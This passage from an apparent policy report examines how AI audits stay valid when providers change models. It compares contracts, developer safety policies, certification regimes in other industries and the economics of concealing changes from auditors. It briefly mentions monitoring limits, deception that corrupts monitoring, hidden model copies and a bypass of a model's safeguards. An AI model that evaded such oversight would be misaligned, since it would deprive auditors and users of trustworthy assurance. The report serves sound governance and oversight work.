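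None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may end the contract if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, but this doesn't keep the audited model running. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation, which it can edit, not in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

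The notice periods in the table apply when a provider withdraws or redirects a model. A provider could keep every promise in the table without telling customers that it had loosened a filter, rewritten a system prompt or changed the numerical precision of a model that stays on sale.

Facchini coded all the passages alone, in one round, with help from a language model, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. A second reader might, for example, question the entry that records the July redeployment of Claude Fable 5 as a new filter on unchanged weights, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't say outright that the weights stayed the same. The notice periods are easier to check because Facchini has published the coding table with web addresses and dates.

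The AI Act may improve these contracts. It will require the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A hiring-tool vendor could use this requirement to demand notice of model changes. But the rule sets no minimum notice period, so a small vendor may have to accept whatever its supplier offers.

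### When developers re-test a changed model

The leading developers also have safety policies that state when they will repeat their own tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies can revise these policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

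Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would comprehensively assess a model if it had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. In February 2026 it dropped these thresholds and rewrote the policy around risk reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. Reporting on a fixed schedule catches gradual change that no single update would reveal, but a model could change soon after one report, and the next might not come for months.

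The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model is first released. Later versions of the same model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

All three policies are triggered mainly by gains in capability. This works for detecting whether a model has learned to help build a weapon, but less well for findings about refusals, bias or sycophancy, which can change while capability stays the same. OpenAI's wording about deployment conditions seems the most likely of the three to cover a weakened filter. None of the policies would clearly have required a new test of GPT-4o before the sycophantic update, which didn't increase the model's dangerous capabilities.

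METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a template based mainly on the EU's code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template has separate parts on monitoring after release, outside assessors and updates to model reports.

### What evaluators know about the released version

An evaluator who tests a model before launch usually has to take the developer's word that the released version is the one they tested. In its August 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to confirm assumptions it couldn't check itself, such as whether training had discouraged the model from revealing certain things in its reasoning. Asking for specific answers is better than relying on silence, because a false answer is harder to excuse than an omission, but the answers still aren't independent evidence.

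Arena requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses versions more directly. A useful confirmation would also cover the system prompt, filters and default settings, and commit the provider to reporting later changes. If the provider also gave the evaluator a cryptographic commitment to the weights, the evaluator could later prove that a file with different weights was not the one it had tested.

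Evaluators who work inside a company could see more than those outside it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both public commitments are voluntary. Their value for models changed after an audit will depend on whether the evaluators can see the log of production changes, whether they may speak publicly about what they find, and who can end their access.

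On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that signed it and then released a changed model without telling its auditor would therefore risk embarrassment but would not face a fine.

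### One update under the main rules

Suppose the provider of Alder, the invented model from earlier, fine-tunes it to write better French. The same update replaces the safety filter with a cheaper one, and the share of requests for malicious software that Alder blocks falls from 98 to 90 per cent. The provider is a large company that has signed the EU's code. A software vendor uses Alder in a tool that ranks job applicants, and employers in Paris and New York use the tool.

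| Rules | Does the update count as a change? | Who must learn of it, and when? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, in force for signatories | Yes, if it materially undermines the case that Alder's risks are acceptable | The AI Office, within five business days of the updated report | Yes, by the provider, before release |
| California's SB 53, in force | Only if it is "substantial" under the provider's own criteria | The public, by the day of release | No, but the provider must summarise any it made |
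| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, if the vendor didn't plan for it and it affects the hiring tool's compliance | No general duty to announce it in advance | Yes, by the vendor itself |
| New York City's Local Law 144, in force | No | Nobody | Only when the yearly audit is due |

The two parts of the update matter under different rules. The weaker filter lets through five times as many dangerous requests, so it could well undermine the provider's case to the AI Office, but it probably doesn't affect how the tool ranks applicants. The French training might change which applicants in Paris reach the shortlist without affecting refusals. The vendor would need to test for that, but it would first have to find out about the update.

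None of the four rules requires the provider to withdraw the certificate or to tell the auditor who certified the 98 per cent figure that the model has changed. An auditor who wants to be told has to require this in its contract with the provider, and can make the certificate lapse if the provider doesn't comply.

### How much should a provider disclose?

The argument for broad disclosure is that the provider already knows about its deliberate changes, whereas outsiders have to work to discover them and often fail. If the provider published a dated entry recording, for example, a filter change on 3 March, every deployer would know when to repeat its tests. Such entries would also help researchers like Dai and colleagues, who found sudden shifts in refusals but couldn't match them to any announcement.

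Security is a serious objection to publishing the details of a change. Attackers can learn where to try from a notice that a provider has loosened its filter for one kind of request, or from a full description of a weakness published before the repair reaches every server. The date of a change and the component affected reveal much less, so a provider could publish those at once, give the auditor the details in confidence, and publish more when the repair is complete.

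Providers also want to protect trade secrets. Their numerical precision and routing rules reveal something about their costs, and a rival could learn from a description of their training data. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise for a long report, but trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a version number, because the number identifies a configuration without describing it.

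The best argument against requiring a full audit after every change is that providers update their services too often. If a provider edits its service every week and each audit takes two weeks, the auditor falls further behind with every edit. Providers might respond by delaying repairs and releasing them together, which would leave users exposed to known faults for longer. This objection hardly applies to disclosure, because software can automatically log each change an engineer makes to a prompt or filter. The log would include many harmless edits, and deployers would soon ignore a stream of unsorted notices. Letting them subscribe to changes in the components their certificate depends on would help.

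## How other industries keep certificates valid after a change

Regulators of aircraft software, security products, medical devices and voting machines had to deal with changing products before AI auditors did. They can't repeat a full assessment after every change, and they don't want the developer to decide alone which changes are harmless. Each regime divides that decision differently between developer and regulator.

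### Aviation tools

Engineers who write aircraft software use other programs to generate code or run tests. If they want to rely on such a tool without checking its output, they must first show that it works, a process called qualification. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-330 as the standard for this. A qualification covers one version of a tool, used for a stated purpose in a stated environment.

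Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases, taken from earlier work by Pothon and colleagues:

- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same as before, the qualification still holds.
- If only the environment has changed, for example through a new operating system, the qualification holds if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
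- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant analyses the impact and renews the affected parts of the qualification.

The size of the change matters less than its effect on the safety objectives that the tool's output supports. A one-character bug fix can be important if it alters which faults a testing tool reports, while a redesigned menu may leave nearly all the earlier evidence valid.

The applicant has to make this argument and convince the regulator, or the qualification lapses. Under AI providers' standard contracts, by contrast, the provider may change the model and the customer has to find out whether the change matters.

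Reviewers use records to compare the qualified version of the tool with the version the engineers used. If a reviewer finds a change the applicant didn't report, the tool's results no longer count as evidence and the engineers have to verify the software some other way. US rules also let the Federal Aviation Administration suspend or revoke an approval that rests on false records.

### Security products

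The Common Criteria are an international standard for assessing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A certificate covers one version of a product in a described configuration. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that develops the standard, sets out what happens when the developer changes that version:

1. The developer tests the changed product, works out which of the original evidence the change affects, and writes an impact analysis report.
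2. The evaluation authority, which runs the national certification scheme, reads the report and decides whether the effect on security assurance is minor or major.
3. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the listing for the existing certificate and publishes a report on the change. This route is called maintenance.
4. If it is major, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where possible, and the authority issues a new certificate.

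*Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, applies a newer version of these requirements, from February 2024, which still distinguishes maintenance from re-evaluation.

Under the European Union's version of the scheme, a major change is any change that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. Editorial changes are minor, as are changes to the product that don't affect the evidence. Because of the word "may", doubtful cases go to re-evaluation.

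Many minor changes can add up to a major one. After repeated maintenance, IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, therefore requires the developer to check the total change since the first certification as well as the latest change. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* adds that maintenance does not extend the certificate's period of validity, so a developer can't keep a certificate valid indefinitely through small approved updates.

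The Common Criteria also have a procedure for products that haven't changed, called re-assessment, in which a laboratory tests the same product against current attacks. CCDB warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered after the original evaluation. If the product fails re-assessment, the European certification body should withdraw the certificate, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. The Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5 would have called for this kind of review, because it cast doubt on earlier findings before Anthropic had changed anything.

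Each certificate names a product version, and the product's guidance explains how customers can check the copy they receive. If the developer releases a new version without reporting it, only the old version remains certified. A security patch is also a change, so a customer who installs one promptly may be running an uncertified product until the authority has dealt with the patch.

### Medical devices with AI

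The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated use. The manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets that threshold, and FDA inspectors can challenge the decision later.

Manufacturers of devices that use AI can instead ask the FDA to approve changes in advance. The agency finalised its guidance on this in December 2024 (Foley & Lardner, *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*) and issued the current version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan set out the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer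 can make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

Suppose a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans finds 94 per cent of strokes, and its manufacturer plans to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The manufacturer's plan could name the test set and forbid release unless the new version finds at least 93 per cent of strokes. The manufacturer and the FDA would agree on that limit before either knew how the retrained program performed, so neither could adjust it to suit the result.

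As in Japan's security scheme, it matters which version an update is compared with. If the plan let each version be up to 1 percentage point worse than the previous one, six updates could reduce the detection rate from 94 to 88 per cent. Applying the same limit to the original version would keep the rate at 93 per cent or above.

A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still need a new submission. Hospitals can identify a device from its label and device identifier, but the FDA relies mainly on manufacturers' records and inspections to learn which software is in use. A manufacturer breaks the law if it sells a device after making a significant change without authorisation, and the FDA can respond with a warning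 letter, seizure or court action.

### Voting and slot machines

The US Election Assistance Commission certifies complete voting systems, including their hardware, software and manuals. States decide whether to require this certification. An accredited laboratory builds the final software from its source code and records the hashes of the files. The manufacturer must supply tools that let election officials confirm that their installed copies match.

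A manufacturer that wants to make a small change without full testing must first persuade the laboratory that the change won't materially alter the system's reliability, function or operation, and the commission then decides. The commission can withdraw a system's certification if the manufacturer changes the system without permission.

Casino regulators use similar checks. An inspector connects a separate device to a slot machine, calculates a hash of its software and compares it with the hash of the approved version. A single altered byte produces a mismatch, so even a minor change fails the check. The maker has to get a new version approved before it is used, and an operator caught using unapproved software risks its licence. Gaming Laboratories International, whose standard many regulators use, requires a way to verify the software that doesn't depend on any security program inside the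 machine. The model identifiers that AI providers return with their answers would not meet this requirement, because the provider's own software writes them.

Signatures catch a change only if someone checks them. In 2003, a California state audit found that Diebold Election Systems had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its voting equipment. The state banned one of Diebold's voting machine models the following year, and the company paid $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit. The inspectors must also be honest. In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer who looked for flaws in gambling software for Nevada's gaming regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins.

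| Regime | A change needs new assessment if it | Who decides | If the developer doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation tools | Affects how the tool's output supports safety objectives | The regulator, after hearing the applicant's case | The tool's results stop counting as evidence |
| Common Criteria | May weaken the assurance in the certificate | The evaluation authority | The new version has no certificate |
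| AI medical devices | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and is outside the approved plan | The manufacturer first, subject to FDA inspection | Selling the changed device is illegal |
| Voting machines | Could materially alter reliability, function or operation | The commission, with a laboratory's advice | The commission can withdraw certification |

All four of these tests for a major change depend on someone's judgement rather than a numerical threshold, and in three of them that person works for the regulator.

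### AI certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues cite information security and aviation as models for "live certification." An AI company would keep a current record of the assumptions behind its certificate and warn auditors of upcoming changes. After a material change, the certificate would be automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. A public tracker would show each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions, much as Common Criteria listings show which versions a certificate covers.

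Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would examine slow-moving parts, such as safety culture and the rules for approving a release, once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the model's behaviour through the API, and alert the auditor when they moved outside the certified limits.

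For Alder, the invented model from earlier, an auditor might check once a year who can approve a release, review each new set of weights, and test the safety filter every day. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of checks shouldn't depend only on how fast something changes. A control against biological weapons may deserve frequent checks even if the company rarely changes it, because a failure could be so serious.

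A certificate can lapse automatically only if the auditor finds out about the change. How likely that is depends on the depth of the audit, which Brundage and colleagues divide into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their January 2026 estimates, which were uncertain for the two highest levels.

| Level | What the auditor can detect about later changes | What the auditor can miss | When it might be possible |
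|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: a few weeks of testing, mainly through an API | Very little, because the auditor stops after the test | Later changes, hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2: months of work with internal documents, logs and interviews | Whether the deployed model matches the tested one, and some configuration changes | Changes in parts the auditor didn't sample, hidden systems and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
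| AAL-3: several years of access to all models and decisions | Behavioural drift, major undisclosed training and changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring system or involves several parties | Early 2027 with enough investment |
| AAL-4: continuous verification, including of hardware | Small hidden training runs and secret copies without safeguards | New methods of evasion and unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Late 2027 with enough investment |

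At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's account of what it has done. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of API testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues say such conclusions go out of date quickly. The auditor can compare several versions during those weeks but cannot know which one the company will serve a month later.

At AAL-2, the auditor would develop statistical signatures of the tested model and use them to check that the deployed model matches it. The experiments described earlier suggest that this check would catch many replaced or retrained models but could miss smaller changes in behaviour.

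Certificates that degrade automatically appear only at AAL-3 in this scheme, because auditors at lower levels lack extensive continuous monitoring. A company could adopt a simpler version today by promising to report changes, but this would work only while the company kept its promise. At AAL-4, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and rewards for whistleblowers would give auditors some protection against a company that broke its promise.

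### One entry in an evidence register

Srivastava's scheme for limiting what a change invalidates, described earlier, keeps each test result as an entry in a register. The entry also rates how strongly the evidence depends on each component, and a table shows what to do when one of them changes:

| The evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
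| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing authorisation until a set deadline but can't justify wider use. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, and the person who authorised the system has to reconsider that decision.

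An entry for Alder's safety filter might look like this:

- **Claim:** the filter lets through at most 20 per cent of the harmful answers that Alder writes. The auditor fixed this limit before the test.
- **Evidence:** the filter let through 20 of 200 harmful answers, or 10 per cent. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 15 per cent, so the evidence supports the claim.
- **Configuration:** the exact weights, system prompt, filter and filter threshold in use during the test.
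- **Dates:** tested on 1 March, with a review due by 1 June and expiry on 1 September.
- **Dependencies:** the filter and the weights are critical, and the system prompt is relevant.

On 10 March the provider adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells Alder to be warmer. If the provider classes this as a minor change, the table requires a review. The reviewer might confirm the evidence because the filter reads Alder's answers, not its instructions. That conclusion could be wrong, because a friendlier tone might make harmful answers harder for the filter to detect. If the provider instead classes the edit as a patch, nobody reviews it.

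On 20 March the provider installs new weights after further training on customer-service conversations. The weights are critical to this entry, so a minor change requires a retest and a major one invalidates the evidence. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 requests for malicious software. The new model refuses 700, compared with 800 before, and the filter lets through 42 of the 300 harmful answers, or 14 per cent. The upper end of the interval is below 20 per cent, so the claim about the filter still holds.

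But the number of harmful answers that reach users has more than doubled, from 20 to 42 per 1,000 requests. The register entry is correct but doesn't show this increase, because it covers only the filter. The register would need a second entry for the filter and model combined.

The result also depends heavily on the provider's labels. If the provider had listed the weights as merely relevant and called the update minor, the table would have required only a review. An update's size is also hard to judge in advance. The medical fine-tuning in *SafeTune*, for example, might have seemed minor.

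Srivastava has rules for some of these problems. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a provider gains nothing by leaving the list empty. An incomplete list is more dangerous, because a change to an omitted component does not affect the entry. The register also doesn't account for the combined effect of many patches. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit for this. Japan's rule of comparing the latest version with the one first certified would be a sensible starting point.

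Srivastava uses invented data to show how a major model update affects four records for a refund agent. One record becomes invalid, one needs a retest, one needs a review and one is unaffected, so the update requires less work than repeating everything.

Zietsman proposes attaching conditions of this kind to the documents that govern an AI system, such as a system prompt. Each document would state which events end its validity, a date for review even if none of them occurs, and who has to start the review. A prompt is fixed text, so an auditor can check it for completeness even though the model's answers vary. That check would help catch missing instructions, but it wouldn't show that the model follows the prompt. Zietsman also promotes a framework for grading such documents but offers no evidence that documents with higher grades make systems safer.

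### Where the analogy is weak

The older regimes mostly deal with products whose intended behaviour is written down. An aviation tool has a list of requirements, and engineers can trace each one to a test. Zietsman reports that European aviation authorities accept that this tracing fails for machine learning, where the link between requirements and behaviour is only statistical. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. An impact analysis can't easily predict how a change will affect a capability that nobody knows about.

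This difficulty affects some parts of an AI system more than others. A server that rejects refunds above a limit is ordinary software, and so are the settings that control which files a model can open. Auditors could apply the older rules to those parts with few changes.

An authority can study an impact report on every change to a firewall, but AI providers also update their products too often for that. An aircraft manufacturer can keep an old testing tool on its own computers for years. Lee and colleagues point out that a business that builds on someone else's language model, however, may not be able to freeze the version it assessed.

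Sometimes performance falls without any change to the product. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. The accuracy of its system for suggesting replacement products fell from 93 to 61 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. A signature check would not have detected the problem. Brecker and colleagues also interviewed 26 experts, who attributed changes in AI systems to accidents, deliberate updates and systems designed to keep learning. The interviews date from 2022, before most companies used chatbots, but chatbots can have the same problem as Instacart's system. An assistant that an auditor tested on routine billing questions may do worse when customers start asking about a new law.

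Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing has agreed thresholds for material changes, while AI does not. The four regimes above don't have a general measure of change either. They use rules about who must report, who decides and what happens when there is doubt.

### Rules that need no general measure

An audit contract could include those process rules now. The provider would report every change to a listed component, and the auditor would decide whether it mattered. The audit result would lapse unless the provider could show that it still held. Each new version would also be compared with the one originally audited.

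Expert judgement will work better for code than for model weights. An experienced engineer can often tell from the code whether an edit to a payment system affects its refund limit, but the fine-tuning experiments showed that nobody can tell from a list of training examples whether training on them will affect that limit. For new weights, a compulsory retest is therefore safer than an expert's opinion of the developer's analysis.

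Limits agreed in advance, as in the FDA's plans, further reduce the need for judgement. For example, Alder's provider and auditor could agree that after any change to the weights, prompt or filter, the auditor will send 1,000 new requests for malicious software, and the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the share of harmful answers must stay below 4 per cent. They could also agree that any new tool needs a separate audit, whatever the test results.

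| Change to Alder | Harmful answers in 1,000 requests | Result under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for better French, with refusals unaffected | 20 (upper end about 3.1%) | The certificate stands |
| Customer-service training | 42 | The certificate lapses |
| Filter loosened to stop 100 of 200 harmful answers | 100 | The certificate lapses |
| Web search added | 20 | A new audit, because the tool is outside the agreement |

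The provider and auditor only have to agree on how many harmful answers are acceptable and which changes the test can't cover, without deciding how different the new Alder is from the old one. Counting all harmful answers also catches the customer-service update, which passed the narrower test of the filter.

These limits catch only the problems that the parties thought to measure. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 could have met strict limits on factual errors and dangerous advice. The FDA has an easier task with a stroke detector, because the device does one job and doctors know which mistakes matter. An agreement for a general-purpose chatbot would need to reserve some of the auditor's time for open-ended testing after each major update, and allow the auditor to suspend the certificate over a problem that no limit covers.

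## The incentive to conceal a change and the price of auditing again

A provider that reports a change to an audited model may have to pay for another audit and delay the release while the auditor works. It can also lose its certificate if the new version fails. Concealing the change avoids all of this unless somebody finds out, so the provider's decision depends on how likely that is and how much it would then lose.

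### When reporting a change pays

Suppose the provider of Alder, the invented model from earlier, loosens the safety filter and would lose $5 million by reporting it. This consists of $0.3 million for another audit, $1.7 million in delayed sales and $3 million from customers whose contracts require a valid certificate. If the provider hides the change, it keeps this gain, g, unless somebody catches it. The probability of that is p, and a provider that is caught loses the whole gain and pays a penalty, F:

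expected profit from hiding the change = (1 − p) × g − p × F

Reporting the change brings neither the gain nor the penalty, so its value on this scale is zero. Honesty therefore pays when:

p > g ÷ (g + F)

If a company gains $5 million by concealing a change and the penalty is $1 million, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, the chance of detection has to exceed 83 per cent to deter concealment. A penalty of $45 million, which is 3 per cent of turnover for a company that sells $1.5 billion a year, lowers that threshold to 10 per cent.

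The formula assumes that a provider gives up its entire gain if caught. In practice, a provider caught after a year has already collected a year's income. If it keeps half the gain, the threshold becomes g ÷ (0.5g + F). With the $45 million penalty, this raises the threshold only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. With the $1 million penalty, no chance of detection is high enough to deter concealment, because even a provider certain to be caught would keep $2.5 million and pay $1 million.

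The chance of detection is also lower than the power of a statistical test, because somebody has to notice the change, prove that the provider made it and hid it, and persuade a regulator or customer to act. If the chances of these steps are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, p is 20 per cent. Mistaken penalties weaken the deterrent further, because honest providers may then have to pay too. If an honest provider had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly paying the $45 million, the threshold would rise from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

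A damaged reputation works like an extra penalty. If losing customers who learned of the deceit would cost a provider $44 million in future profit, a $1 million fine would deter it as much as a $45 million fine would without that loss. But concern for reputation can also encourage concealment. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety incidents can cause a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure safety information and assessors a reason to soften their conclusions. A provider that publishes its changes may also look less reliable than a rival that publishes nothing.

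None of this applies to changes the provider doesn't know about, such as the image-encoding bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026. If the penalty covers only known changes, a provider can reduce its risk by not testing its own updates. Requiring providers to log every edit to the weights, prompts and filters removes that incentive, at least for deliberate edits.

### What another audit might cost

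There is very little evidence on prices. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level about $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these as loose estimates with very high uncertainty and don't base them on invoices. No auditor of leading AI models appears to publish its fees, and there seems to be no public figure for repeating an audit after a change.

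A repeat audit might be cheaper than the first because the auditor has already written the tests and negotiated access. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and shared set-up costs to bring prices down, but also say that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings.

Some assessors offer a smaller repeat assessment. UMass Chan Medical School runs an AI Assurance Lab that decides whether a corrected system needs a limited reassessment or a new full one. It confirms the scope, schedule and fee in writing before starting. Changes that may trigger a reassessment include a new model version, material changes to prompts and changes to the sources the system searches. The list makes clear what counts as a change, but a provider that learns the fee only after reporting a change can't budget for it beforehand.

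Fixing the fee in the first contract would help, but in the Alder example the fee is only $0.3 million of the $5 million that the provider gains by hiding the change, and most of that gain comes from avoiding lost sales. Suppose the certificate stayed valid during the re-audit as long as the provider had reported the change promptly. If the new version then passed, the provider would lose only the fee, and the threshold with a $1 million penalty would fall from 83 to 23 per cent. But customers would use an untested version for several weeks, so this grace period would suit a change to a writing assistant better than a change to a filter against biological weapons.

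### How often to look for hidden changes

An auditor that can't rely on the provider's reports can repeat the audit at regular intervals. Frequent audits cost more in fees, while infrequent ones leave people relying on out-of-date results for longer. Let c be the fee for one audit, r the number of hidden material changes a year, and L the loss from relying on a stale result for a whole year. If changes happen at random times, the average one occurs halfway between two audits and goes unnoticed for half the interval, T:

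cost per year = c ÷ T + r × L × T ÷ 2

As the interval gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c ÷ (r × L))

Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for an audit fee is $300,000. If there are two hidden changes a year and each year of reliance on a stale result loses $15 million (both invented figures), the best interval between audits is √0.02 years, or about 52 days. Fees and stale results then each cost about $2.1 million a year, for a total of $4.2 million.

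If the provider reported each change and the auditor re-tested the model at once, the total cost would be $0.6 million a year, for two audits. Truthful disclosure therefore saves about $3.6 million a year in this example. Of that, $1.5 million is audit fees and $2.1 million is losses that customers avoid, so the provider would receive less than half of the benefit even if it had been paying for all the audits.

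The formula is reliable only when r × T is small, because it counts the loss twice if two changes occur between the same two audits. Here r × T is 0.28. Correcting for the double counting gives an interval of 57 days and a cost of $4.0 million, which are close enough to the simple formula's results for planning. The next table uses the simple formula and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best interval | Yearly cost if changes are hidden | Yearly cost if changes are reported |
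|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 52 days | $4.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Fee of $1 million | 94 days | $7.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Eight changes a year | 26 days | $8.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Loss of $60 million a year | 26 days | $8.5 million | $0.6 million |

If the provider reported three out of every four changes, the auditor would still have to look for the rest. The best interval between audits would only double, to about 103 days, and the total cost would be about $2.6 million.

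Some of these intervals are impractical. Even the lowest level of audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so an auditor on a 26-day schedule would often have to start the next audit before finishing the last one.

Regular audit dates also help a dishonest provider. If it makes each change the day after an audit, the stale result lasts for the whole interval instead of half of it. The best interval then falls to about 37 days and the yearly cost rises to $6.0 million. A provider that knows the date could also restore the audited version for the test, and the auditor would never find the change. Unannounced tests through ordinary user accounts make this substitution much harder.

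A cheap automated check can make many of the full audits unnecessary. Suppose a check costs $3,000, including staff time, and the auditor repeats the full audit only when the check finds a change. The same formula gives an interval of about five days between checks. The checks and the remaining stale periods cost $0.4 million a year, and two full audits bring the total to about $1.0 million. This recovers most of the value of disclosure without relying on the provider to report changes.

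But this assumes that the check catches every material change and never raises a false alarm. With about 70 checks a year and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would do three or four needless audits a year, at a total cost of about $1 million. A second cheap test to confirm each alarm would be a sensible precaution.

### Announcing how much the auditor will inspect

An auditor can spend less if the provider follows the rules because it expects inspections. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

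Suppose the gain is still $5 million and the penalty $45 million. An inspection costs $0.3 million and catches a hidden change 80 per cent of the time, and an undetected change costs customers $5 million. To deter the provider, an auditor acting for the customers has to inspect just over 12.5 per cent of the time, because the chance of detection must exceed 10 per cent, which is 12.5 per cent of 80 per cent.

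If the auditor decides in secret each time, it has no reason to inspect a provider it believes to be honest, and a provider that expects no inspection will cheat. In equilibrium, the provider hides a change 7.5 per cent of the time and the auditor inspects 12.5 per cent of the time. The customers' expected cost is then $375,000 each time the provider has an opportunity to cheat. If the auditor instead publicly commits to inspecting slightly more than 12.5 per cent of the time, the provider has no reason to cheat, and the expected cost falls to about $37,500. A larger penalty would not reduce cheating when the auditor decides in secret, because the auditor would respond by inspecting less.

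In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) find a similar benefit in a more detailed game about machine unlearning, the removal of particular people's data and its influence from a trained model after they ask for deletion. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. In the game, the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the share of data removed, so removing twice as much data causes four times the loss. The auditor chooses how many statistical tests to run. If the company fails any of them, it must pay a fine and unlearn the data properly.

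Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor gets better value by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. They also find the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company then complies less fully and each test is more likely to catch it. For changed models, this would suggest that auditors need fewer tests to police large hidden changes than small ones.

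In simulations based on real data, announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent compared with an existing method. A percentage that large usually means the starting figure was close to zero, so it is a poor guide to what a real auditor would save. The comparison with model changes is also imperfect, because an auditor can see from a company's deletion requests that there is something to check, but gets no such warning of a hidden change to a model. An auditor can announce the number of inspections and still keep the dates and questions secret.

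### Who pays the auditor

So far the auditor has acted for the customers, but the audited company often pays for the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI generally get their funding from both philanthropy and developers. They say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work and continued access to future models.

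When a client reports a change, the auditor has a financial interest in whether the change is ruled material. Ruling it material earns the auditor a fee for a re-audit but may displease the client and lose its business. The risk of losing the client probably outweighs the fee when the client can easily switch to another auditor. An auditor that withdraws a certificate may also fear a lawsuit, especially if the client's share price falls. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, provided that somebody remains liable for harm.

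Other professions limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that may come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. Frequent re-audits make that limit hard to meet. Seven audits a year at $300,000 each, roughly the schedule in the main example, cost $2.1 million. To keep this client below 10 per cent, the auditor would need more than $21 million a year in total fees. Evaluators of leading models are mostly small. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at about 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditing may need a higher limit because it has so few clients.

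Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of money for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a company with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million, enough for 66 audits at $300,000 each. Providers would also no longer have a reason to hide a change to avoid the audit fee. Evidence on how well these arrangements work is limited, and Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them yet, but they say insurer-funded and regulator-funded audits deserve particular attention. Two of their many co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and could benefit from insurer-funded audits.

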